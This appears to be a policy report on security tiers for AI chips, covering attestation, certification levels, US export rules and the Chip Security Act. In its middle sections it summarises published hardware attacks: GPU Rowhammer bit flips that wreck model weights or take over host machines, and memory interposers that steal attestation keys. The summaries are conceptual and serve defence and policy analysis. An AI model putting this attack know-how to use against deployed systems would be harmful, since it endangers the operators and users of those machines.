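# Security rules for AI hardware in critical sectors and in consumer products

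## What security tiers for AI hardware are and what they protect

A security tier is a group of products, uses or buyers that must meet the same security requirements. The armed forces, healthcare and communications are critical sectors because a failure in any of them would endanger lives or basic services. For the chips and devices that run artificial intelligence (AI), the questions are whether these sectors should have a stricter tier than consumer products and who would set the rules.

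No government or alliance has adopted a single scheme of security tiers for AI hardware. Instead, there are separate laws, purchasing rules and proposals, each with its own purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the ones that deal with AI computing power. For instance, US export rules limit who may buy the fastest chips, and the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Other rules cover the same chips indirectly, by regulating products that contain them, such as scanners and routers.

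AI hardware takes several forms. Data-centre accelerators are chips built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. A common example is NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) with 80 billion transistors. Gaming graphics cards do the same kind of arithmetic, and anyone can buy one in a shop. Smaller chips run AI models inside medical devices and network equipment. The hospitals and telephone companies that buy this equipment seldom choose the chips. Phones and tablets also have AI circuits, and they store their owners' messages and payment details.

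### Security functions inside a chip

NIST, the US standards agency, describes the physical platform as the first layer of security, on which software controls depend. The H100 is a convenient example.

The factory fuses secret keys into the chip. These keys and the circuits that guard them form the root of trust, on which the chip's other security functions rest. When the H100 starts up, it runs secure boot, which checks that the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, carries a valid signature from the maker. The chip also takes a digital fingerprint of the code it loads. According to NVIDIA, it then opens a secure session with the driver software on the main processor and signs the fingerprints to produce an attestation report, a signed statement of the chip's identity and the software it is running. The recipient compares the fingerprints with known good values before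 trusting the chip with any data. NVIDIA offers a remote service for checking these reports, so in practice the maker often verifies its own chips.

A valid report shows that the chip is genuine and runs the firmware its maker signed, but not whether that firmware has flaws or a back door the maker put there.

Confidential computing builds on these functions. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps the data isolated or encrypted during that work, so that the company operating the machine cannot read it. The first versions covered only the main processor and its memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the extension to GPUs, which NVIDIA introduced with the H100 generation because large language models had moved so much computation to GPUs. For an AI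 company that rents machines, the data to protect include the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

Chips need different protections against an attacker who can work on them in a laboratory. Tamper-evident hardware shows that someone has interfered with it, as a broken seal does. Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference difficult, for example with a hard coating over the circuits. Some devices also erase their keys when they detect an intrusion. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, NVIDIA designed the H100's security functions for clouds in which several customers share a machine, and they do not protect the GPU's operation against physical attack.

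How much tamper protection is enough depends on the attacker. Ansari distinguishes commercial firms, which would mostly evade rules through software, from well-funded private groups, which can buy equipment for reading secrets out of a chip's power consumption or disrupting it with voltage spikes. States have semiconductor laboratories that can rewire a circuit with an ion beam. Ansari argues that chips need not be tamper-proof even against states, because rewiring thousands of them one at a time would be far too expensive. It is enough that an attack leaves traces for an inspector to find, as in the international monitoring of nuclear material. This argument is persuasive for a treaty, because inspectors return to check the chips. It works badly for a drone lost over enemy territory, because the side that lost it will never be able to inspect it, so the chip has to resist the attack or erase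 itself.

### What the rules are for

Hardware security rules serve at least four aims, and the aims disagree about which hardware is sensitive.

When the aim is to keep the user's service running, a device's tier should depend on what happens to patients or callers when it stops. A cheap chip in a ventilator therefore belongs near the top, and an expensive accelerator that computes shopping recommendations belongs near the bottom.

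If the aim is to protect data and model weights, the protection a chip needs depends on how valuable the information is and who can get at the chip. An accelerator holding a leading company's weights is an obvious target, but it is kept behind locked doors. A phone holds far less valuable information, but its owner may lose it in public. The phone may therefore need stronger physical protection than the accelerator, even though the accelerator needs stronger protection against all other threats.

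Features on the chip are less able to keep out a hostile supplier, because the supplier controls them. Secure boot, for example, accepts malicious firmware that the maker has signed. Ansari considers this kind of compromise the more serious threat from states, because a back door inserted during design, fabrication or packaging affects an entire production run, whereas physical tampering has to be repeated on each chip. A stronger casing doesn't prevent such a back door. The remaining options are to inspect the design and the factory, or to refuse the supplier.

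Governments also want to keep chips, and the computing power they provide, from forbidden users. The adversary may be the chip's owner, who has physical possession of it and plenty of time to attack it. The tier for this purpose depends on how much computing the chip can do, so a fast gaming card may belong in a higher tier than any chip in an intensive-care ward.

These aims can conflict in a single piece of hardware. Ansari describes a proposal called Offline Licensing, under which a GPU would fall to 1% of its performance once its licence expired. This would soon make a smuggled chip nearly worthless, but it would do the same to a legitimate chip in a hospital that failed to renew in time, or whose government had fallen out with the country issuing the licences. Ansari predicts political resistance from importing states, because a remote off-switch gives leverage to the few states that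 produce chips, chiefly the United States. The practical problem seems to me at least as awkward for a tier system, because a feature that raises a chip's grade for export control can lower its grade for continuity of care.

### Four ways of sorting hardware

Lawmakers have to turn these aims into categories that a company can apply. One way is to sort chips by performance. US export law does this with two classification codes, 3A090 and 4A090, which define restricted chips by performance thresholds. Anyone with a chip's technical specifications can tell whether it is restricted. But Ansari points out that a restricted buyer may combine many slower chips, and the controls provide no means of detecting this.

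Sorting by function means assigning a product to a tier based on what it does. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, places firewalls in a stricter class than most other connected products. The class doesn't depend on who buys the product, so the maker knows it before the first sale.

If tiers depend on how hardware is used, the same component can change tier after it leaves the factory. For example, a graphics card in a gaming computer is outside medical-device law, but the same card becomes part of a regulated device when it is installed in a scanner that helps to diagnose patients. The scanner's maker must then account for the card, though it may know little about the card's firmware.

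The last method is based on who is buying or selling. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), a standard better known as FIPS 140-3, is mandatory for US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information. Private companies can choose to adopt it. Rules that bar particular foreign suppliers from telephone networks are based on the seller.

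Different authorities assign tiers by different methods, so one chip can fall under several tiers that don't correspond to each other. An H100 falls under US export controls because of its speed, whether the buyer is a hospital or a film studio. A federal agency that relies on the chip's encryption must also check whether it is validated under FIPS 140-3, which doesn't depend on speed.

### Requirements and the evidence for them

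Two tiers may have the same requirements but differ in assurance, which covers the evidence that a product meets them and the independence of whoever gathered that evidence. The maker may declare that its product complies, an outside laboratory may test it, or a state body may examine the results and issue a certificate. EU law calls such procedures conformity assessment.

Common Criteria (2022), an international standard developed with security agencies and other public bodies from twelve countries, almost exclusively grades the evidence of a product's security. Its seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) specify how closely an evaluator must examine a product and how capable an attacker the product must withstand during testing. iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 15408-5:2026* (2026), the current European edition, lists the same seven levels.

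| Level | Depth of examination | Attacker assumed in testing | Intended situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functional and penetration tests, and a search for publicly known flaws | Basic | Threats not serious |
| EAL2 | Adds basic design information and the developer's test results | Basic | Older systems, or limited access to the developer |
| EAL3 | Adds controls on the development environment | Basic | Moderate assurance without major re-engineering |
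| EAL4 | Adds the implementation itself, such as source code | Enhanced-basic | Ordinary commercial products whose makers accept extra cost |
| EAL5 | Adds semi-formal design descriptions | Moderate | High assurance, planned from the start |
| EAL6 | Adds a formal model of selected security policies | High | High-risk situations with valuable assets |
| EAL7 | Adds formal design descriptions and complete independent confirmation of tests | High | Extremely high-risk situations |

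Common Criteria gives EAL4 as the highest level that makers could probably afford to retrofit to an existing product line, so a defence ministry that required EAL5 or above for AI accelerators would, in most cases, be asking for a new design. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function that evaluators can analyse mathematically. A root of trust might qualify, but a whole GPU with 80 billion transistors almost certainly would not.

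Interpreting a high EAL also requires the maker's list of claimed security functions, because the evaluators examine only those claims. A chip can earn a high level for protecting its keys even if nobody has evaluated the circuits that run the AI model.

FIPS 140-3 sets four levels of requirements, and only for the cryptographic module, the part of a product that encrypts data and holds keys. atsec (2019), a testing laboratory, summarises the physical security requirements for the first three: Level 1 calls for production-grade components, Level 2 for tamper evidence and an opaque covering, and Level 3 for a strong enclosure or coating, with detection and response if someone opens a cover. Level 4 is for places where nobody can guarantee physical security. *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, from Utimaco, a vendor with an interest in the stricter level, describes a foil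 that senses an intrusion and triggers the erasure of the secrets inside.

The choice of level is supposed to depend on the application and its surroundings. A working group from government and industry drew up the first version, published in 1994, for data ranging from low-value administrative records to information that protects lives, and for locations ranging from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected one. This is close to a tier system for critical sectors, except that it also considers the physical location.

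Components in consumer devices can receive the same security level as data-centre hardware. NIST's *Certificate #5030* (2025) covers the key store in a family of Apple chips and gives it Level 2 overall, with Level 3 for physical security. The accompanying security policy (Apple, 2024) states that these chips are in ordinary iPads. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre product, also has Level 2 overall, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA through the process. The comparison is loose because Apple's certificate covers only a small, separate section of the chip, and the iPad itself was not graded.

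Under FIPS 140-3, the maker of a cryptographic module hires an accredited laboratory to test it. A joint programme of NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then reviews the laboratory's report and validates the module. This review is useful because the maker pays the laboratory, which may also do other work for it. For Apple's key store, for example, atsec both prepared the public security policy and served as the testing laboratory. NIST states in the standard that conformance is not sufficient to make a module secure, and it leaves each agency to judge the remaining risk.

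Independent checking also takes time. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a copy of the official list of products under test, shows that the H100 was added on 22 February 2024. The same list contains entries from mid-July 2025, so the chip spent at least almost seventeen months on it. Relying on older certificates is no longer a good way to avoid such delays, because validations under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*, and NIST tells agencies not to base purchases on that list. If hospitals or ministries had been allowed to buy only validated accelerators, they would have had to use their existing hardware for those seventeen months.

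## What attacks on consumer and server chips have shown

Since 2025, researchers have attacked both consumer graphics cards and validated accelerators, and a card's price has been a poor guide to how well it withstood the attacks. The type of memory, the settings and who had access to the machine mattered more. A ministry that waits seventeen months for a validated accelerator may therefore not get the stronger protection it presumably expects.

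### Flipping bits in graphics memory

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. If a program opens the same row often enough, charge leaks from the rows beside it until a 0 turns into a 1 or the reverse. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program change data that it has no permission to write. Researchers had studied it in the main memory of ordinary computers for about a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it in the separate memory of an NVIDIA GPU.

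The researchers attacked the RTX A6000, a card for professional workstations that cloud companies also rent out. In their scenario, the attacker is an ordinary user with no special privileges who takes turns on the card with the victim. They attacked four of the card's memory banks, out of at least 192, and found eight bits they could flip.

A single bit flip was enough to ruin each of five image-recognition models that store each weight as a 16-bit number. Part of that number is an exponent, which sets its magnitude, and flipping the exponent's top bit typically multiplies the weight by 65,536. One such flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80% to under 0.1%, and the other four models did no better. The attackers could not choose which weight they hit, but they needed eight attempts on average to destroy 99% of a model's accuracy. Flips in less significant bits had almost no effect. A hospital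 would quickly notice a model that gets nearly every image wrong, so this experiment is stronger evidence that attackers could disrupt a service than that they could secretly manipulate its results.

The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits so that the hardware can repair a wrong bit. On the A6000 this is a system-level setting, and it is off by default because it reduces performance and usable memory. Lin and colleagues measured a loss of up to 12% of memory bandwidth and a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning applications. The check bits occupy about 6.5% of the memory, or roughly 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes.

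The security news site The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA urged customers in July 2025 to turn on error correction. The advice covered workstation and data-centre products from several generations, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. A hospital can probably accept a model that runs 10% slower with error correction on, but a cloud company sells computing time, so it has a reason to leave the setting off. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default.

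### From spoiled data to control of the computer

The attacks of 2026 had a more serious target, the page tables that a GPU keeps in its own memory to record which parts of memory each program may use. A program that flips a bit in these tables can become able to rewrite its own permissions. *GPUBreach* used this to copy encryption keys and a language model's weights out of the card's memory, and then to take over the host computer.

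Most computers have a circuit, the IOMMU, that can block that last step by limiting which parts of the main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, but some systems leave it off. Two other attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, reached the main memory only with the IOMMU off. GPUBreach succeeded with it on, because NVIDIA's driver relied on data that the card had written, which the attackers could corrupt.

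In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues also tested whether the first A6000 was unusually vulnerable. They found flips on 16 of 17 A6000 cards, and none on eight cards of the next workstation generation, the RTX 6000 Ada. Among the 16, the rate ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte, a seventeenfold difference. This variation complicates certification because a laboratory that tests one or two samples could pick the card that shows no flips and approve the whole model.

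In *GeForge*, Wan extended the attack to the RTX 3060, a consumer gaming card. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) gives 1,171 bit flips for that card and 202 for the A6000. Flip counts vary so much between individual cards that these totals do not prove the gaming card is weaker.

### When error correction fails

Until the summer of 2026, error correction appeared to stop all of these attacks. The A6000's error correction can repair one wrong bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error, in which case the hardware changes a correct bit and continues running.

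Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to produce far more bit flips. With error correction off, they counted between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer experiment. At such rates, some flips fall close enough together to defeat error correction. The team could test this directly only on their own A6000, because the company renting out the other three cards did not let customers turn error correction on.

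On the A6000 with error correction on, the researchers caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that it repaired wrongly without any warning. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. The team estimates that an attacker could cause about one per hour, which would put a cloud machine out of service for around five and a half hours a day. The silent error may be worse for AI. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* points out that, on a card that trains or serves a model, it can leave a wrong weight that nobody will find.

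Both kinds of error also let the team take control of the host computer. The detected errors gave them about ten milliseconds before the card shut down, which was enough if the IOMMU was off. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on.

Error correction still made the attack much slower. An attacker using the new method needed about a minute to gain control through an A6000 with error correction off, but when it was on, the team needed four days of preparation and then less than two minutes. An administrator watching the card's error counts might notice the attack during those four days, although Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

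The table combines the results from these experiments. An administrator can turn "system-level" correction on or off. "On-die" correction is built into the memory chips and works automatically.

| Card | Main market | Error correction | Bit flips in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | Gaming | Outside NVIDIA's 2025 advice | Yes |
| RTX 3080 (laptop), RTX 4090 | Gaming | Outside NVIDIA's 2025 advice | None |
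| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | Workstations | System-level | Yes, with correction off |
| RTX A6000 | Workstations | System-level | Yes, with correction off or on |
| RTX 6000 Ada | Workstations | System-level | None |
| A10, A30, L4, L40 | Data centres | System-level | None |
| A100 | Data centres | On-die | None |

None of the data-centre cards in the table showed bit flips, but neither did the RTX 4090, a consumer gaming card. The A10 resisted the attack even though it belongs to the same generation as the A6000 and uses the same type of memory. The researchers do not know why. The memory in the unaffected cards may have better internal defences, or it may be vulnerable to a more sophisticated attack. Both server and consumer cards can have on-die correction, including the H100 and the RTX 5090, a gaming card. This correction can hide single flips without preventing them.

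NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, summarises the update for its members. NVIDIA now recommends using error correction together with the IOMMU, monitoring systems more closely and reviewing how users share cards. It also recommends data-centre products for "higher-assurance environments", which is close to a security tier set by the manufacturer.

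The experiments only moderately support this last recommendation. Data-centre cards from the A100 onwards can confine a memory error to the program that triggered it, so other users' work continues. This would matter to a hospital that runs several diagnostic models on one card. But according to Lin and colleagues, these cards rely on error correction of the same strength, so three wrong bits in one block could still go unnoticed if an attacker managed to produce them.

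### Attacks by someone who can open the server

A Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the card but doesn't need physical access to it. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing for attackers who can open the machine: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the isolated area in which confidential computing takes place. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both encrypt the data that the processor sends to the server's main memory.

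The TEE.fail team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, placed a small device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted traffic. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000 and consisted of ordinary electronics. SC Media explains that the weakness was deterministic encryption, in which the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text. An observer who can guess some of the data can therefore build a dictionary and use it to decode the rest. The team recovered secret keys this way, including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

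Attacks on server processors have carried over to newer hardware. Intel (2025) states that WireTap and Battering RAM worked on its third-generation Xeon server processors, which use DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the WireTap method to DDR5 memory and the next three Xeon generations. It also defeated AMD's SEV-SNP, even with an additional protection called Ciphertext Hiding.

An attacker who opens one machine and copies its attestation key can sign attestation reports for another machine that has no protection. The customer checks the signature, finds it valid and sends over the data or the model weights. The key still works after the attacker removes the interposer, so a later inspection of the server may find nothing wrong.

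NVIDIA's confidential computing also failed, without anything being attached to the GPU. It relies on a protected main processor as well as the protected GPU, and keys stolen from the processor were enough to defeat it. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could then run AI workloads without any of the promised protections. A buyer could not have learned of this weakness from the H100's own FIPS certificate, which covers a module in the GPU but not the processor next to it. A security tier for confidential AI work would therefore have to cover the whole server.

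Intel replied that its protections did not cover physical attacks of this type and that TEE.fail did not change this. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

This reply is reasonable for an organisation that runs its own servers behind locked doors. Confidential computing still makes it harder for a remote intruder who has taken over the operating system to read the data, although this protection has also failed at times. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software-only attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. The reply is much less satisfactory for a customer who rents a server, because the staff of the company that owns the server are the people best placed to attach an interposer, and the customer bought confidential computing to avoid having to trust them.

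### Physical exposure as a reason for tiers

These results suggest that a chip needs protection of its own if it will leave a guarded data centre. This is only a partial argument for a stricter tier in critical sectors, because it doesn't separate them from consumer products. A hospital's main servers may be in a locked room, but a field hospital, a roadside base station and a drone are about as exposed as a phone, and an attacker has more to gain from them.

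The exposed sites also differ. Someone who captures a drone can take as long as they like with it, but the owner knows it is gone and can stop trusting its keys. At a base station, an intruder might attach a device at night and leave it there while the network continues to use the equipment, so an alarm or a seal that reveals the visit would be useful. In a field hospital, many people pass close to the equipment, and staff may be too busy to check it.

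TEE.fail tested servers with removable memory modules, so its results do not show how well the hardware in such places would resist attack. Many small devices have their memory soldered to the board, which leaves no slot for an interposer. An attacker would need a different tool, which might cost more or less than $1,000.

For Rowhammer, the order of risk is almost the reverse. The attacker has to run a program on the GPU, and the places where strangers can do this are rented cloud machines and shared research computers, many of them well guarded. OSG tells its members to deal with shared systems first. Its pool has at times included the RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, though neither the researchers nor NVIDIA has confirmed that this model is vulnerable. If a drone or a hospital scanner runs only its maker's software, an attacker can't use Rowhammer on it until someone has broken into it. A vulnerable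 gaming card inside a closed scanner may be safer from this attack than a professional card in a guarded but shared data centre.

Sorting hardware only by sector would miss both patterns. It would make more sense for a regulator to ask who can run programs on the chip and who can physically reach it, and then use the sector to judge how much harm a successful attack would do.

### What the chip, the building and updates can protect

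Some weaknesses are built in at the factory, because the design determines how easily a memory cell loses its charge, whether the memory has on-die error correction and how the processor encrypts its traffic. Lin and colleagues recommend memory that counts how often a program opens each row and refreshes the neighbouring rows before they lose data. Nobody can add this feature to a card already in use, so a buyer who wants it has to ask for it in the purchase contract.

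Only physical control of the site, or an enclosure that serves the same purpose, keeps an interposer away from today's servers. Locks and guards do nothing against a Rowhammer attacker, who is a customer with a valid account. They also protect the building's owner better than they protect the owner's customers, because the staff who have access are part of the risk to those customers.

Updates can repair the software around the hardware. GPUBreach reached the host computer through NVIDIA's driver, and it proposes that the driver check everything it receives from the card. The driver could also keep page tables away from memory that users can reach, which would make the takeover much harder. These changes would leave the memory cells as weak as before, and OSG warns that a driver update alone does not fully solve the problem. Updates, like secure boot, do not protect against a back door from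 the maker, because the maker also writes the updates.

Error correction, the IOMMU and limits on sharing can be turned on without a new chip or a better building, as long as someone accepts the loss of speed or income. In the GPUThor experiments, the customer was willing to turn on error correction, but the cloud company did not offer the setting. A law that applied only to the sale of chips could not have changed this, because the cards already had error correction when they left the factory. The law would have to apply to the company that operates them.

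## US export rules: data-centre chips, gaming chips and location checks

Export controls normally apply when a chip crosses a border. After that, the exporting government has little control over who runs the chip or where. US law already treats data-centre chips more strictly than gaming chips, and a bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would extend the government's reach to the years after the sale. Both the existing performance limits and the bill separate data-centre chips from nearly everything else, without a separate tier for hospitals or telephone networks.

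### How the rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the export controls. Classification 3A090 covers chips, and 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. In October 2023, BIS set limits for 3A090 based on two numbers.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. It is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

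TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip that supports several number formats gets the highest of their scores. AI chips typically do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the two formats usually give similar scores. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total counts as two operations. Makers often advertise double the speed, which the chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data, but BIS does not count this gain.

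Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this second measure, a maker could stay under the TPP limit by selling small, efficient chips that buyers could combine in large numbers.

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
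| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

These limits apply in full to chips designed or marketed for data centres, so a company can't avoid them by designing a chip for games and then advertising it to cloud companies. 3A090 covers other chips only if their TPP is at least 4,800.

Exporters needed a licence to ship data-centre chips in class a to China. For class b chips, and for gaming chips that reached 4,800, the 2023 rules let exporters notify BIS in advance and ship unless BIS demanded a licence.

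### Four cards under the formula

NVIDIA's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. That is more than three times the limit. The RTX 4090 performs about 661 trillion, which gives a TPP of 5,285. This is 10% over the limit, so the card falls under 3A090 even though it is a gaming card.

NVIDIA responded with a version for the Chinese market, the RTX 4090 D, which has 11% fewer arithmetic units. It performs about 588 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of 4,707, 2% below the limit.

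| Card | Market | TPP | Chip area | Performance density | Result under the 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centres | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | Class a |
| L40 | Data centres | 2,896 | 609 mm² | 4.8 | Class b |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 609 mm² | 8.7 | Class a, with the lighter procedure |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | 4,707 | 609 mm² | 7.7 | Outside 3A090 |

The last three cards use the same basic chip design. The 4090 D has over 60% more processing performance than the L40, but only the L40 falls under the controls, because NVIDIA markets it for data centres. If NVIDIA marketed the 4090 D the same way, its density of 7.7 would put it in the top class.

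Gaming cards are poorly suited to training large AI models, which is a technical reason to be lenient with them. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on a standard H100, and it lacks the fast direct links that H100s use to exchange data when training a large model together. A buyer who wants to train a leading model would need many more gaming cards, and slow communication between the cards would take away much of their speed. These drawbacks matter less for running a smaller model that fits on one card.

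The marketing test is easy for companies to apply, but it is a poor guide to where a card ends up, since gaming cards have also been used in shared research computers. The test also doesn't take into account whether a chip is used in a critical sector. Accelerators that a hospital buys for its own server room are controlled, while a scanner built around a gaming card below the limit falls outside 3A090.

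### From a short bill to the defence package

Border controls have not kept restricted chips out of China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into the country in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviews, warns that such totals are very uncertain because researchers have to guess how much smuggling goes undetected. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes.

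The way companies sell chips makes smuggling easier. A chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, and smugglers can divert it at each sale. Most of these chips are made outside the United States, so many never pass through a place where US officers could stop them. TechSpot reported that BIS had no information about where the chips went after export.

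In May 2025, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), it would have required chipmakers to include technology for verifying a chip's location before exporting it. In August, the US House of Representatives (2025) published a draft amendment that would also have required, within a year, that every covered chip have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export.

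The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a broader version in March 2026. It required the mechanism to show, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. An inspector or a trustworthy company could also do this without tracking software. By June, the requirement was weaker and applied only as far as it agreed with recommendations that the Commerce Department had not yet written.

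The bill then moved into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version would include it and two related bills. In December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), which cleared the way for their inclusion.

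All three bills are in the House's final version, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as capable as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment.

Support grew after lawmakers questioned Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, about the diversion of chips to China and his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation, Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information.

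The measures were not yet law on 9 December 2026. A senior Republican had released the text of the defence bill the day before, and Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. The bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), also covers subjects unrelated to chips, such as submarines and forest management, so few members are likely to reject the whole bill over one chip provision.

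However, chip measures have dropped out of a defence bill at a late stage before. In 2025, NVIDIA lobbied, with the White House's support, to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before customers in restricted countries.

### What the June 2026 text would require

The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the full text of the Chip Security Act as Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed it in late June. Negotiators had until December to change it, so some details may differ in the final bill.

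It lists four kinds of "chip security mechanism", and the Commerce Department would decide which to require:

- regular audits or inventories at the site where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips
- regular statements from a US company, its subsidiary or another body the department trusts, confirming that all the chips are accounted for
- location checks by ping, in which a trusted server measures how long a chip takes to reply
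- any other method that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The company statements, which the bill calls "attestations", depend on the company's word, unlike the signed reports that chips produce. A US company may make these statements only if it keeps secure control of the chips from operation to disposal.

| Time after the bill becomes law | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
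|---|---|
| Immediately | Start assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Report its recommendations to Congress |
| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exports |
| 2 years, then yearly for three years | Assess stronger mechanisms |
| Up to 2 years after an assessment | Require stronger mechanisms, if it finds them appropriate |

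If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the final rule would be due by the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030. The duty applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it would not automatically cover chips already in foreign data centres, including those smuggled into China.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that these deadlines are much too long. The blog post, whose author disclaims legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic" in the provision on audits. Buyers who know when inspectors are coming can move evidence beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits. The June text does not prohibit the Commerce Department from ordering unannounced audits, but it does not require them.

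The department could set different requirements for different regions and parties, depending on national security, foreign policy and the risk of diversion. This would create security tiers based on the buyer. An allied defence ministry might have to provide only a yearly inventory, while a little-known reseller might have to accept frequent location checks. A private hospital that bought its servers through such a reseller could then face stricter checks than a foreign army. Basing requirements on the buyer is sensible for catching smugglers, but it does not account for how much harm a failure would cause.

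The department must consult companies in the supply chain, security and privacy experts, academics and research organisations. It need not consult foreign governments, although their citizens and companies would own the chips. But the regulations must explain how the checks would work in countries whose laws require data to stay in the country or protect privacy. The department's report may also recommend looser export rules for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms, which would give importing states a reason to accept them.

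Once the rule is in force, the department could keep a register of each exported chip's location and current user, and require information from almost anyone involved in selling or guarding the chip. It could also order companies to report a chip if its mechanism shows signs of tampering or fails to confirm that the chip is where it should be. The owner would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

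### Limits and exemptions in the June text

A chip that failed the check would keep working. Under the June text, the law does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (software that stops a chip from working outside a set area) or anything else that could hinder the chip's functions. A hospital with a faulty location check would get an inquiry from BIS but keep its computing power, which avoids the most serious conflict between export control and continuity of care. Under Offline Licensing, the hospital would lose that power.

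The law also does not direct the department to order location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. Companies could therefore add the checks through software or firmware on existing designs. Such checks are quicker to introduce but probably easier to defeat than checks built into a redesigned chip, because they cannot rely on new tamper-resistant parts.

These limits specify only what the act does not direct the department to do, which is narrower than a prohibition. The same list preserves the department's powers under other export laws. A future administration that wanted a kill switch would have to find the authority outside the act.

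The checks would not apply inside the United States or to chips "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". Ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic would also be exempt. The department would have to keep updating its list of covered products so that only data-centre products remain on it.

For gaming cards, this exemption goes further than 3A090. BIS oversees exports of the RTX 4090 because of its speed, but the card would not need a location check afterwards. A gaming card in a drone or a field hospital would not need one either, however exposed it is, because the bill is aimed at large stocks of computing power and a single stolen card adds little to them.

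The department could also waive any of the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would first have to find that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips that carry no such mechanism. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding, but the competitive risk is real, because a buyer who dislikes American location checks may prefer a Chinese chip.

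### How a ping locates a chip

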